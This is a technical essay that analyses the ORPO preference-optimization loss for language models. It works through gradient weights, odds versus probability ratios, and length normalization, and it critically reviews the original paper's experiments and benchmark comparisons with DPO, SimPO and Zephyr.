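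These weights apply to average log-probabilities, so each answer's weight is divided evenly among its tokens. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, each chosen token gets 0.0054 and each rejected token gets 0.0007. The ratio per token is about eight to one, compared with sixteen to one for the whole answers. A short rejected answer therefore receives a stronger penalty per token than a long one.

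The next table keeps the chosen answer at −0.7 and $\lambda$ at 0.1, and varies the rejected answer.

| Rejected answer, mean log-probability | $\delta$ | Upward weight on chosen | Downward weight on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.990 | 1.197 | 9.951 |
| −0.1 | 0.906 | 1.180 | 0.952 |
| −0.5 | 0.610 | 1.121 | 0.155 |
| −0.7 | 0.500 | 1.099 | 0.099 |
| −0.9 | 0.410 | 1.081 | 0.069 |
| −1.5 | 0.226 | 1.045 | 0.029 |
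| −3.0 | 0.050 | 1.010 | 0.005 |

### When the rejected answer is very improbable or almost certain

As $P_l$ approaches 0, so does $\delta$, and the factor $1/(1 - P_l)$ approaches 1. Both contributions of the odds-ratio term therefore vanish, leaving only the SFT loss, which still pushes the chosen answer up with a weight of 1. It is useful for the odds-ratio term to vanish here because the model gains almost nothing from making an already improbable answer even less probable.

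This bears on an argument by Gorbatovski and colleagues that the separate supervised loss may be redundant. They show that the odds-ratio term already contains a negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log P_w - \log(1 - P_l) + \log\big(P_w(1 - P_l) + P_l(1 - P_w)\big)$$

The algebra is right, but the last term cancels part of the first. In the worked example, $-\log P_w$ alone would give the chosen answer a weight of 1, while the whole expression gives it 0.81. When the rejected answer is at −3.0, the weight falls to 0.10. The supervised part of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$ therefore shrinks along with the switch. That may not matter after a separate SFT stage, which is what Gorbatovski and colleagues propose. But in one-stage training, a base model would lose most of its instruction training on every pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

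At the other extreme, as $P_l$ approaches 1, $\delta$ approaches 1 and $1/(1 - P_l)$ grows without limit. In the first row of the table, the downward weight is more than eight times the upward one. The gradient of unlikelihood training also contains a division by $1 - P$. Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, warn that this division can make the gradient explode, and see this as a reason unlikelihood training easily damages a model's language.

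The weight of 9.95 is less dangerous in ORPO than it looks, because the gradient of $\log P_l$ shrinks as the weight grows. Raising a token's raw score by a small amount raises its log-probability by only $1 - p$ times that amount, where $p$ is the token's probability. If every token in the rejected answer has the same probability, this factor cancels the division by $1 - P_l$. The total downward push on the scores of the answer's tokens is then $\lambda \delta$, or 0.099 in the first row. If the probabilities differ, the push is smaller, because $P_l$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which never exceeds their arithmetic mean.

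Dividing by $1 - P$ therefore keeps the penalty from fading on answers for which $P$ is close to 1, without making the push on the scores unbounded.

### What happens to the probabilities in training

Hong and colleagues tracked the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers in two sets of runs. One set trained OPT-350M on HH-RLHF with the ORPO loss and $\lambda = 1.0$. The rejected answers became less probable during training, the chosen ones did not, and the log odds ratio rose steadily. In their pilot study, which used the same model and data but only SFT with no penalty, both kinds of answer became more probable. Hong and colleagues conclude that ORPO keeps what SFT teaches about the domain while making unwanted answers less likely.

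The ORPO paper also describes the chosen answers' log-probability as on par with the pilot, but the plotted values do not support this. They run from about −2.5 to −2.2 for the pilot and from about −1.8 to −0.9 for ORPO, though both use the same model and dataset. The two runs may have differed in some other way, such as the number of epochs or the method of averaging, so it is safer to compare only the direction of the curves.

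A more informative experiment used Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three values of $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | More probable | No decrease, and close to the chosen answers |
| 0.5 | More probable | Less probable |
| 1.0 | Less probable | Less probable, with a wider gap |

The results at $\lambda = 0.1$ matter most in practice, because Hong and colleagues used this value for their main Mistral models. At this setting, training does not make the rejected answers less probable than they were at the start. Hong and colleagues write that the chosen answers become more probable in order to minimize $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$, but the weights suggest that the rise comes mostly from ordinary SFT. In the worked example, the supervised loss supplies 1.00 of the total upward weight of 1.08. None of the three Mistral runs uses $\lambda = 0$, so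 the plots cannot show how much of the small gap comes from the penalty.

The run with $\lambda = 1.0$ conflicts with the conclusion from OPT-350M. At the same $\lambda$, chosen answers kept their probability in the small model but lost some in the larger one. Both the model and the dataset changed, so it is unclear which made the difference. The form of the loss is evidently not the only thing that determines what ORPO preserves from SFT.

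DPO can behave the same way. *Gradient-Gated DPO* describes chosen and rejected answers both losing probability after the switch from SFT to DPO, even as the gap between them grows. The drop is more surprising in ORPO, where the supervised loss works against it.

### Entangled gradients

The weights alone do not determine whether an answer's probability will rise or fall, because the two answers share parameters, so a push on one also moves the other. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this gradient entanglement and derives general conditions for when each answer gains or loses probability. It lists ORPO among the losses affected but does not work out the conditions for it or test it in experiments, though the conditions are easy to apply to ORPO.

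Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of $\log P_w$ and $\log P_l$, let $a$ be the upward weight and $b$ the downward weight, and let $\eta$ be the size of a small step. To a first approximation, the step changes the two log-probabilities by

$$\Delta \log P_w \approx \eta\,\big(a \lVert g_w \rVert^2 - b \, g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log P_l \approx \eta\,\big(a \, g_w \cdot g_l - b \lVert g_l \rVert^2\big)$$

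The inner product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how far the two gradients point in the same direction. When it is positive, making the chosen answer more probable also raises the probability of the rejected one, and making the rejected answer less probable also lowers that of the chosen one. In the pilot study, training on chosen answers alone made the rejected ones more probable, which suggests that the inner product is usually positive.

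Suppose the two gradients have equal length. The rejected answer then loses probability only if the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, is less than $b/a$. For the pair in the worked example, this gives:

| $\lambda$ | Upward weight $a$ | Downward weight $b$ | Rejected answer falls if cosine is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
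| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 1.81 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$, even a slight similarity between the gradients raises the rejected answer's probability. This fits the Mistral run, where the rejected answers started to lose probability only at larger values of $\lambda$. The supervised loss causes the increase. Without it, the limit for this pair would be 0.85 at any $\lambda$. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* finds that adding a likelihood term makes the chosen answer's probability more likely to rise. In ORPO, this term also makes the rejected answer's probability less likely to fall.

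Shared wording is one source of similarity. A token that occurs in both answers after nearly the same text has about the same log-probability gradient in each. If the answers have equal length, DPO's upward and downward pushes on this token cancel. Using a somewhat different approximation, Tuan and Wang find that DPO lowers the probability of shared tokens in both answers once the chosen answer is more probable than the rejected one. They do not analyze ORPO, but its weights in the example leave a net upward push of 1.08 − 0.07 = 1.01, so ORPO keeps training the model to produce the shared wording.

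The conditions do not explain why Mistral's chosen answers lost probability at $\lambda = 1.0$. With weights of 1.81 and 0.69, the chosen answer falls only if $g_w \cdot g_l$ is more than 2.6 times $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$. Even if both gradients pointed in the same direction, the rejected answer's gradient would need a norm at least 2.6 times that of the chosen one's. That could happen when the rejected answer is much shorter, because its gradient is then averaged over fewer tokens, but it seems unlikely for a typical pair.

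The calculation describes a single small step on one pair. Training batches contain many pairs, so one pair's chosen answer can lose probability because of another pair's rejected answer. The AdamW optimizer also rescales each parameter's update, which changes the direction of the step. Either effect might account for the fall, but Hong and colleagues did not measure the gradients.

### The effect of lambda on MT-Bench

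Hong and colleagues used MT-Bench to compare the Mistral models trained with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1.0$. The model trained with $\lambda = 1.0$ did worse on extraction, math and reasoning, where questions usually have a definite answer, but better on STEM, humanities and roleplay, which leave more room for style. They write that the choice of $\lambda$ depends on the model and its purpose.

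The pattern is plausible, but the evidence is limited. MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, so a few answers can noticeably change a category's score. The comparison uses only one model at each setting and leaves out the run at 0.5, in which the chosen answers gained probability while the rejected ones lost it. Including that run might have shown whether the weaker math and reasoning come from the penalty itself or appear only once the chosen answers start to lose probability too.

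Hong and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the model adapting too closely to the chosen answers in the training data. This is hard to reconcile with their plot, in which those answers became less probable at $\lambda = 1.0$, so the lost probability must have gone to other text. *Gradient-Gated DPO* describes a "squeezing" effect in DPO, in which both answers in the pair become less probable while probability concentrates on outputs that were already likely. If the same happens in ORPO, a large $\lambda$ might reinforce a confident general style more than the exact content of the chosen answers, which would hurt most on questions with one right answer. Testing this would require tracking the probability of answers outside the training pairs.

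## Why odds and not probabilities

The preference part of the ORPO loss needs a measure of how probable the chosen answer is relative to the rejected one. The simplest is the probability ratio, $\text{PR} = P_w / P_l$. A loss of $-\log \sigma(\log \text{PR})$ would also allow one-stage training without a reference model. Hong and colleagues argue that this loss would suppress rejected answers too strongly, and support this with a simulation and a training experiment.

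### The argument

Their reasoning has four steps:

1. For the same pairs of likelihoods, log odds ratios spread more widely than log probability ratios.
2. Both pass through the same log-sigmoid, so the loss reaches a given value at a smaller gap between the two answers if it uses the odds ratio.
3. With the probability ratio, training has to open a wider gap, mostly by making the tokens of the rejected answer less probable.
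4. This is harmful in one-stage training, because the model has not yet adapted to the domain. Suppressing these tokens too strongly could make its output degenerate.

The argument is therefore not an objection to probability ratios in general. DPO uses them after SFT, when the model already writes acceptable answers.

### The simulation

Hong and colleagues compared the spread of the two ratios by drawing 50,000 pairs of numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 to represent the likelihoods of two answers. They plotted each pair's log odds ratio and its log probability ratio, multiplying the latter by a factor $\beta$ of 0.2 or 1.0 because existing methods include such a factor. The log odds ratios spread much more widely than the log probability ratios, which peaked sharply around zero.

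If $X$ is uniform, $-\log X$ has an exponential distribution with variance 1, so the difference between two independent draws has variance 2. The log odds of $X$ have a logistic distribution with variance $\pi^2/3$, so the difference between two independent draws has variance $2\pi^2/3$.

| Quantity | Standard deviation | Share between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| log OR | 2.57 | 32% |
| log PR, $\beta = 1$ | 1.41 | 63% |
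| log PR, $\beta = 0.2$ | 0.28 | 99% |

The direction of the difference does not depend on the uniform draws, because

$$\log \text{OR} = \log \text{PR} + \log \frac{1 - P_l}{1 - P_w}$$

Both terms on the right are positive when the chosen answer is more probable and negative when it is less probable. The log odds ratio is therefore further from zero than the log probability ratio for every pair of unequal likelihoods. How much further depends on the size of the likelihoods, which makes the uniform draws a problem.

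### Real likelihoods are lower

Half of the simulation's uniform draws are above 0.5, but the probabilities in Hong and colleagues' plots for OPT-350M and Mistral 7B are lower. The average log-probabilities there run from about −2.5 to −0.9 per token, which corresponds to a $P$ between 0.08 and 0.41. If log-probabilities were spread evenly over that range, the standard deviation would be 0.82 for the log odds ratio and 0.65 for the log probability ratio at $\beta = 1$. The log odds ratio's spread would be 25% wider, compared with 81% in the simulation. This estimate is rough because the plots show batch averages, and single answers vary more.

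Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025), in *RainbowPO*, found a useful way to express the difference. They proved that $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}$ is never larger than the loss for a length-normalized probability ratio with a $\beta$ that varies from pair to pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} \le -\log \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{1 - P_l}\big[\log P_w - \log P_l\big]\Big)$$

The proof assumes that the chosen answer is more probable, but the bound holds for any pair because the log odds are a convex function of $\log P$. The bound is also close to the actual loss when the two answers have similar likelihoods. In the worked example, with log-probabilities of −0.7 and −0.9, the factor $1/(1 - P_l)$ is 1.69 and the bound is 0.539, compared with an actual loss of 0.527.

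For $P_l$ between 0.08 and 0.41, the factor ranges from 1.09 to 1.69. ORPO's odds ratio therefore behaves much like a probability ratio with a $\beta$ slightly above 1 that increases as the rejected answer becomes more probable.

A base model gives the training answers low likelihoods before it has learned the domain. At a log-probability of −2.5, the odds ratio and the probability ratio differ by only about 9%. The two ratios are most alike early in training, when the choice between them is supposed to matter most, and this weakens the argument about domain adaptation.

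### The gap needed to reach a given loss

The claim about the gap is correct for a probability ratio with $\beta \le 1$. Suppose the chosen answer stays at −0.7 and the preference term must fall to 0.256, its value in ORPO when the rejected answer is at −1.5.

| Ratio in the loss | Rejected answer must fall to | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | −1.50 | 0.80 |
| Probability ratio, $\beta = 2$ | −1.32 | 0.62 |
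| Probability ratio, $\beta = 1$ | −1.93 | 1.23 |
| Probability ratio, $\beta = 0.2$ | −6.87 | 6.17 |

Training does not stop when the loss reaches a particular value, so the last row is less alarming than it looks. Both losses keep falling however large the ratio gets. How far apart the answers end up depends on how strongly each step separates them, how the supervised loss responds, and how long training lasts. A small $\beta$ also makes the gradient smaller, so a loss that requires a wide gap may produce only weak updates toward it.

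One clear advantage of the odds ratio is that its loss can approach zero even if the rejected answer's probability stays the same, because the odds of the chosen answer have no upper limit. A probability cannot exceed 1, so if the log-probability of the rejected answer stays at −0.9, the probability ratio cannot exceed 2.46, and its loss at $\beta = 1$ cannot fall below 0.34. This difference fits Hong and colleagues' view that the odds ratio gives priority to generating the chosen answer. But to bring the odds-ratio loss down to 0.256 through the chosen answer alone, its log-probability would have to reach −0.35, far above the averages in their plots.

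### Which ratio pushes harder?

In the gradient, the downward weight on the rejected answer, before multiplication by $\lambda$, is $\delta/(1 - P_l)$ for the odds ratio. For a probability ratio scaled by $\beta$, the chain rule gives a weight of $\beta/(1 + \text{PR}^\beta)$.

The comparison is simplest when $P_w = 0.5$. The chosen answer then has odds of 1, so $\delta = P_l$, and the two weights with $\beta = 1$ are

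$$\text{odds ratio: } \frac{P_l}{1 - P_l}, \qquad \text{probability ratio: } \frac{P_l}{P_l + 0.5}$$

The two weights have the same numerator, so they are equal when their denominators match, $1 - P_l = P_l + 0.5$, which gives $P_l = 0.25$. The odds ratio pushes the rejected answer down harder than the probability ratio does when $P_l$ is above 0.25, and less hard when it is below.

| $P_l$ | Odds ratio | PR, $\beta = 1$ | PR, $\beta = 0.2$ | PR, $\beta = 2$ |
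|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.063 | 0.001 |

For other values of $P_w$, setting the weights equal at $\beta = 1$ leads to a quadratic equation in $P_l$:

$$(1 - 2P_w)P_l^2 + 2P_w P_l - P_w^2 = 0 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad P_l = \frac{P_w}{1 + \sqrt{2(1 - P_w)}}$$

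The odds ratio pushes the rejected answer down harder than the probability ratio does until the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities reaches a crossover point. The crossover is at a gap of 0.74 when the chosen answer's log-probability is −0.9, and 0.86 when it is −2.5. In the worked example the gap is 0.2, and the downward weight is 0.69 for the odds ratio and 0.45 for the probability ratio.

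The odds ratio is milder than the probability ratio only for pairs that the model already separates well. This is still useful because it limits how far training drives a rejected answer down. When the rejected answer is very improbable, the odds ratio pushes it down $1 - P_w$ times as strongly as the probability ratio does, which is half as strongly when $P_w = 0.5$ but 92% as strongly when $P_w = 0.08$. Suppression is therefore not milder throughout training, particularly in the early steps on a base model, when the two answers have similar likelihoods.

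### Beta and lambda change the comparison

The $\beta = 0.2$ column comes closest to showing the danger that Hong and colleagues describe. The push is weak at first, but it barely fades as the rejected answer becomes less probable. It is stronger than the odds ratio's push once $P_l$ falls below about 0.075, and six times as strong at 0.01. Given enough steps, such a loss could keep lowering the probability of answers that the model would hardly ever write anyway.

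Raising $\beta$ solves this problem without using odds. With $\beta = 2$, the gradient on well-separated pairs shrinks even faster than with the odds ratio.

High values of $\beta$ are also normal for a length-normalized ratio. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) uses such a ratio and recommends a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5. Small values such as 0.1 are common in DPO, which sums log-probabilities over the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, a $\beta$ of 0.1 on the sum is equivalent to a $\beta$ of 10 on the average. The simulation's uniform draws can only represent length-normalized likelihoods, since the probability of a whole answer is practically zero. A $\beta$ of 0.2 therefore suits them poorly and makes the probability ratio look far more extreme than it would be in a sensibly tuned method.

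SimPO is an imperfect counterexample because its loss also contains a margin $\gamma$, which Meng and colleagues set between 0.5 and 1.5. The loss subtracts this margin from the difference in scores, so the answers have to be further apart to reach the same loss. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, a loss of 0.256 requires a gap of 1.12, compared with 0.80 for the odds ratio.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned $\beta$ separately for ORPO's odds ratio and for SimPO in four setups, after a separate SFT stage and without the supervised term:

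| Setup | Best $\beta$, odds ratio | Best $\beta$, SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit summaries | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The odds ratio worked best with a smaller $\beta$ in three of the four setups, as expected from a score that spreads more widely. All of its best $\beta$ values were below 1, so after SFT the models did better with a loss that pushes for a wider gap than the original ORPO loss does. This suggests that the mildness of the original loss is not always an advantage, though it does not contradict Hong and colleagues, who were concerned with models that had not been through SFT.

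The weight $\lambda$ has a larger effect on the strength of the penalty than the choice of ratio does. For likelihoods between 0.08 and 0.41, replacing the odds ratio with a probability ratio at $\beta = 1$ raises or lowers the downward weight by less than a factor of two. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1.0 to 0.1 cuts that weight by a factor of ten. In the Mistral runs with different values of $\lambda$, that change alone determined whether the rejected answers lost any probability. If a probability ratio suppressed rejected answers too strongly, lowering $\lambda$ would be an obvious fix to try before changing the ratio.

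### The training experiment

Hong and colleagues also trained with each ratio on UltraFeedback, using the same hyperparameters. The log-probabilities of the rejected answers quickly fell below −4 with the probability ratio, but with the odds ratio they fell that far only after the model had begun to overfit. At −4 the average token has a probability of about 0.018, which is strong suppression. The earlier drop with the probability ratio is in the direction the argument predicts.

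The paper does not give the base model, $\beta$ or $\lambda$ for these runs, so it is hard to say what caused the difference. The weights derived above do not predict such a large effect. For a chosen answer at −1.5 and $\beta = 1$, the probability ratio gives a smaller weight than the odds ratio until the rejected answer is about 0.8 lower. When the rejected answer is at −4, the weights are 0.076 for the probability ratio and 0.062 for the odds ratio. With $\beta = 0.2$, the probability ratio's weight is even smaller over most of that range. A much larger $\beta$ might explain a rapid fall, as might a probability ratio computed without length normalization. Small differences can also build up over thousands of steps, and this single-pair calculation leaves out how pairs affect each other.

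Using the same hyperparameters for both ratios may have made the comparison unfair, because a value of $\lambda$ that suits one can be too high for the other. A fair comparison would tune $\lambda$ separately for each. The experiment also tracked only log-probabilities. Hong and colleagues warn that excessive suppression could lead to degenerate text, but they did not compare the two models' answers. The experiment therefore shows that one particular probability-ratio loss lowered the probability of rejected answers faster, but not whether the resulting model was worse.

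Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a fairer test and found that the type of score matters little after tuning. But they used a separate SFT stage, so their result is not direct evidence about one-stage training.

### The role of length normalization

The two ratios differ only because ORPO averages over tokens, since $1 - P$ is practically 1 for the probability of a whole answer. The earlier pair of answers, with total log-probabilities of −140 over 200 tokens and −90 over 100, gives these values:

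| | log PR | log OR |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer probabilities | −50 | −50 |
| Length-normalized likelihoods | 0.200 | 0.365 |

With normalization, the two logarithms in the first row differ by a factor of 1.8. The difference without it is less than $10^{-38}$, which is too small to affect any training run.

Length normalization also changes the sign of both logarithms, which has a larger effect than the choice of ratio. Meng and colleagues explain that when the chosen answer is longer, a loss based on total log-probabilities forces the model to inflate the probabilities of long sequences. When they removed the normalization from SimPO, the model tended to write longer but worse answers.

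The following table compares the scores that ORPO, SimPO and DPO give to an answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens. Each method subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and applies the log-sigmoid to the difference.

| Method | Score of an answer | Averaged over tokens | Reference model | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ | No | Yes | None |
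| SimPO | $\dfrac{\beta}{\lvert y \rvert} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \beta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$ | Yes | No | Margin $\gamma$ inside the sigmoid |
| ORPO | $\log \dfrac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}$ | Yes | No | Supervised loss on the chosen answer |

ORPO is much closer to SimPO than to DPO. Zhao and colleagues point out that ORPO used length normalization before SimPO did, and that researchers had overlooked the connection. Apart from the supervised loss and the margin, ORPO and SimPO differ only in the division by $1 - P$ and the factor $\beta$.

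Because DPO's score is relative to the reference model, an answer can score well and still be improbable. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, DPO's score and average log-probability ranked the two answers in the same order in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO and ORPO avoid this mismatch because their scores always increase with $P$.

Length normalization can also help a method that uses neither odds nor a reference-free score. When Zhao and colleagues added it to DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 41.9% to 44.3%, and the average answer became about 10% shorter. So if ORPO does better than a method based on whole-answer probabilities, some of the improvement may come from length normalization rather than from the odds.

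## The original experiments

Hong and colleagues tested ORPO at two scales. For OPT models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, they ran every competing method themselves and scored the answers with a reward model. For base models of 2.7 to 7 billion parameters, they used public benchmarks and took most of the competing methods' scores from leaderboards.

### Small models scored by a reward model

The small-scale experiment trained OPT models of three sizes on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. It compared ORPO, which started from the base model, with SFT for one epoch on the chosen answers, and with DPO and PPO, which both started from the resulting SFT model. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF.

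Hong and colleagues trained two reward models on each dataset. They used the one based on OPT-350M for PPO and the one based on OPT-1.3B to evaluate the finished models. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the OPT-1.3B reward model scored ORPO's answer higher, averaged over three rounds of sampling.

| Dataset | Model | Against SFT | Against DPO | Against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
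| HH-RLHF | OPT-125M | 84.0 | 41.7 | 66.1 |
| HH-RLHF | OPT-350M | 82.7 | 49.4 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | OPT-1.3B | 78.0 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
| UltraFeedback | OPT-125M | 73.2 | 48.8 | 71.4 |
| UltraFeedback | OPT-350M | 80.5 | 50.5 | 85.8 |
| UltraFeedback | OPT-1.3B | 69.4 | 57.8 | 65.7 |

ORPO beat SFT and PPO in every comparison. It lost to DPO at 125M parameters, roughly tied with it at 350M and beat it at 1.3B. The standard deviations over the three rounds are about one percentage point or less, but they reflect only the randomness in sampling answers. Training again with a different random seed could change the results by more.

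Hong and colleagues emphasize that ORPO's win rate against DPO rises with model size. This could mean that ORPO improves with size or that their DPO runs got worse. ORPO's win rate against SFT suggests the second explanation, since it is lower at 1.3B than at 125M on both datasets. One can also estimate DPO's win rate against SFT by assuming that the odds of winning multiply, as in the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. The odds of DPO beating SFT are then ORPO's odds against SFT divided by its odds against DPO. For OPT-125M on HH-RLHF, this gives 5.25 / 0.715 = 7.3, or a win rate of 88%.

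| Estimated win rate of DPO over SFT | 125M | 350M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88% | 83% | 59% |
| UltraFeedback | 74% | 80% | 62% |

These estimates are rough because real win rates may not follow the model. Still, they suggest that DPO improved on SFT much less at 1.3B than at the smaller sizes. The trend in ORPO's favor may therefore be due more to a weak DPO run at the largest size than to ORPO itself.

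Hong and colleagues found that PPO's answers had low rewards, which they attributed to PPO's instability and a mismatch between the two reward models. They trained PPO with the 350M reward model but scored its answers with the 1.3B one.

### AlpacaEval

The larger base models were Microsoft's Phi-2, Meta's Llama-2 and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. Hong and colleagues trained all three with ORPO on UltraFeedback alone. They released two versions of the Mistral model. The alpha version used the usual binarized UltraFeedback, according to KAIST AI's *Mistral-ORPO-⍺ (7B)*. The beta version used 61,000 pairs from a copy of the dataset that the company Argilla had cleaned, according to KAIST AI's *Mistral-ORPO-β (7B)*.

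The main comparison was with Zephyr-β, which also starts from Mistral 7B. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (*Zephyr*, 2023) trained it with SFT on about 200,000 UltraChat dialogues and then with DPO on UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B), ORPO | 6.35 (0.74) | 71.80 (1.59) |
| Phi-2 (2.7B), SFT then DPO | 0.78 (0.22) | 50.63 (1.77) |
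| Phi-2 (2.7B), SFT only | 0.11 (0.06) | 48.37 (1.77) |
| Llama-2 (7B), ORPO | 9.44 (0.85) | 81.26 (1.37) |
| Llama-2 Chat (7B) | 4.96 (0.67) | 71.34 (1.59) |
| Llama-2 Chat (13B) | 7.70 (0.83) | 81.09 (1.38) |
| Mistral-ORPO-β (7B) | 12.20 (0.98) | 91.41 (1.15) |
| Mistral-ORPO-α (7B) | 11.33 (0.97) | 87.92 (1.14) |
| Zephyr-β (7B) | 10.99 (0.96) | 90.60 (1.03) |
| Zephyr-α (7B) | 8.35 (0.87) | 85.76 (1.23) |

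Llama-2 trained with ORPO clearly beat the 7B Llama-2 Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. It scored 4.48 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, a gap of about four standard errors. The Mistral models' lead over Zephyr-β is much less certain. Mistral-ORPO-β scored 1.21 points higher than Zephyr-β on AlpacaEval 2, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.4 if the two errors are independent. Mistral-ORPO-α scored only 0.34 points higher than Zephyr-β on AlpacaEval 2, and 2.68 points lower on AlpacaEval 1.

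These are all raw win rates, which favor long answers. KAIST AI later reported a length-controlled win rate of 14.7% for Mistral-ORPO-β on AlpacaEval 2. This is higher than the original 12.20%, so long answers probably did not inflate the original score. A proper comparison with Zephyr-β would also require that model's length-controlled score.

### MT-Bench, IFEval and tests of knowledge

On MT-Bench, Mistral-ORPO-β and Zephyr-β are practically tied:

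| Model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 Chat 70B | 6.99 | 6.73 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-ORPO-α | 7.49 | 6.96 | 7.23 |
| Mistral-ORPO-β | 7.64 | 7.00 | 7.32 |
| Zephyr-β | 7.68 | 6.98 | 7.33 |

The Mistral-ORPO models did about as well as Zephyr on second-turn questions, although UltraFeedback contains only single-turn conversations and Zephyr's SFT data had several turns. They were weak in coding and math, which Hong and colleagues think is due to the small amount of training data.

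The ranking on MT-Bench also depends on the judge. In the blog post *Reference-free Monolitic Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO)*, Hong reports scores of 7.60 for Mistral-ORPO, 7.40 for Zephyr-β and 7.23 for GPT-3.5-turbo, with Google's Gemini-Pro as judge. With GPT-4 as judge, Tunstall and colleagues list GPT-3.5-turbo at 7.94 and Zephyr at 7.34. The change of judge reversed the order of these two models and shifted the gap between them by 0.77 points, which is more than the differences between Mistral-ORPO and Zephyr.

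IFEval needs no judge model, and it shows ORPO's largest lead over Zephyr. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Prompts, strict | Prompts, loose | Instructions, strict | Instructions, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 Chat 70B | 44.36 | 53.42 | 54.68 | 63.19 |
| Zephyr-β | 42.33 | 45.47 | 54.92 | 57.67 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 52.13 | 57.12 | 63.43 | 68.23 |
| Mistral-ORPO-α | 50.09 | 50.83 | 59.95 | 61.63 |
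| Mistral-ORPO-β | 52.87 | 55.64 | 63.55 | 66.19 |

Mistral-ORPO-β followed all instructions in 52.87% of prompts under the strict rule, compared with 42.33% for Zephyr-β. With 541 prompts, the gap is about 3.5 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. However, KAIST AI measured only its own models and took the scores for Zephyr, Llama-2 and Mixtral from a post on Twitter. Differences in prompt format or generation settings could account for some of the gap.

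Hong and colleagues also compared Mistral-ORPO-β with Zephyr-β on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. Zephyr-β scored higher on ARC (62.0 against 60.7) and MMLU (61.1 against 59.5), while Mistral-ORPO-β scored higher on HellaSwag (85.0 against 84.4) and Winogrande (79.6 against 77.7).

### Weak two-stage baselines

Phi-2 is the only larger model for which Hong and colleagues report benchmark scores for both ORPO and their own two-stage training. ORPO scored much higher on AlpacaEval 2, at 6.35% against 0.78% for SFT followed by DPO. But the two-stage baseline was weak, with the equivalent of about six wins in 805 comparisons, and the SFT model that DPO started from had the equivalent of less than one.

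On Llama-2, the two-stage baseline produced outputs that "could not be evaluated", both after one epoch of SFT and after three further epochs of DPO. Hong and colleagues see this as support for ORPO, which learned from the same limited data. ORPO did work where their version of the pipeline failed, but unusable output is clearly not the normal result of SFT and DPO on Llama-2 models. TULU-2-DPO, a 13B model based on Llama-2 and trained with SFT and then DPO, scored 10.12% on AlpacaEval 2 in KAIST AI's published comparison. It is larger than the 7B ORPO model and had different training data, so comparing their scores would not be a fair test of the two methods.

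The training settings may explain part of the failure:

| Run | Peak learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, Hong and colleagues | $10^{-5}$ | 1 |
| DPO, Hong and colleagues | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | Up to 3 |
| ORPO, Hong and colleagues | $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | Up to 10 |
| SFT, Zephyr | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1 |
| DPO, Zephyr | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 |

Both teams used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for DPO, but Hong and colleagues used ten times Zephyr's learning rate. For SFT, they used half of Zephyr's rate and trained only on the chosen answers in the preference pairs. They therefore combined a light SFT stage with an aggressive DPO stage. Learning rates are strictly comparable only at the same batch size, and Hong and colleagues do not give theirs for DPO. But Zephyr's DPO rate is not unusual. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) lists DPO rates of $3 \times 10^{-7}$ to $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for Llama and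 Mistral models.

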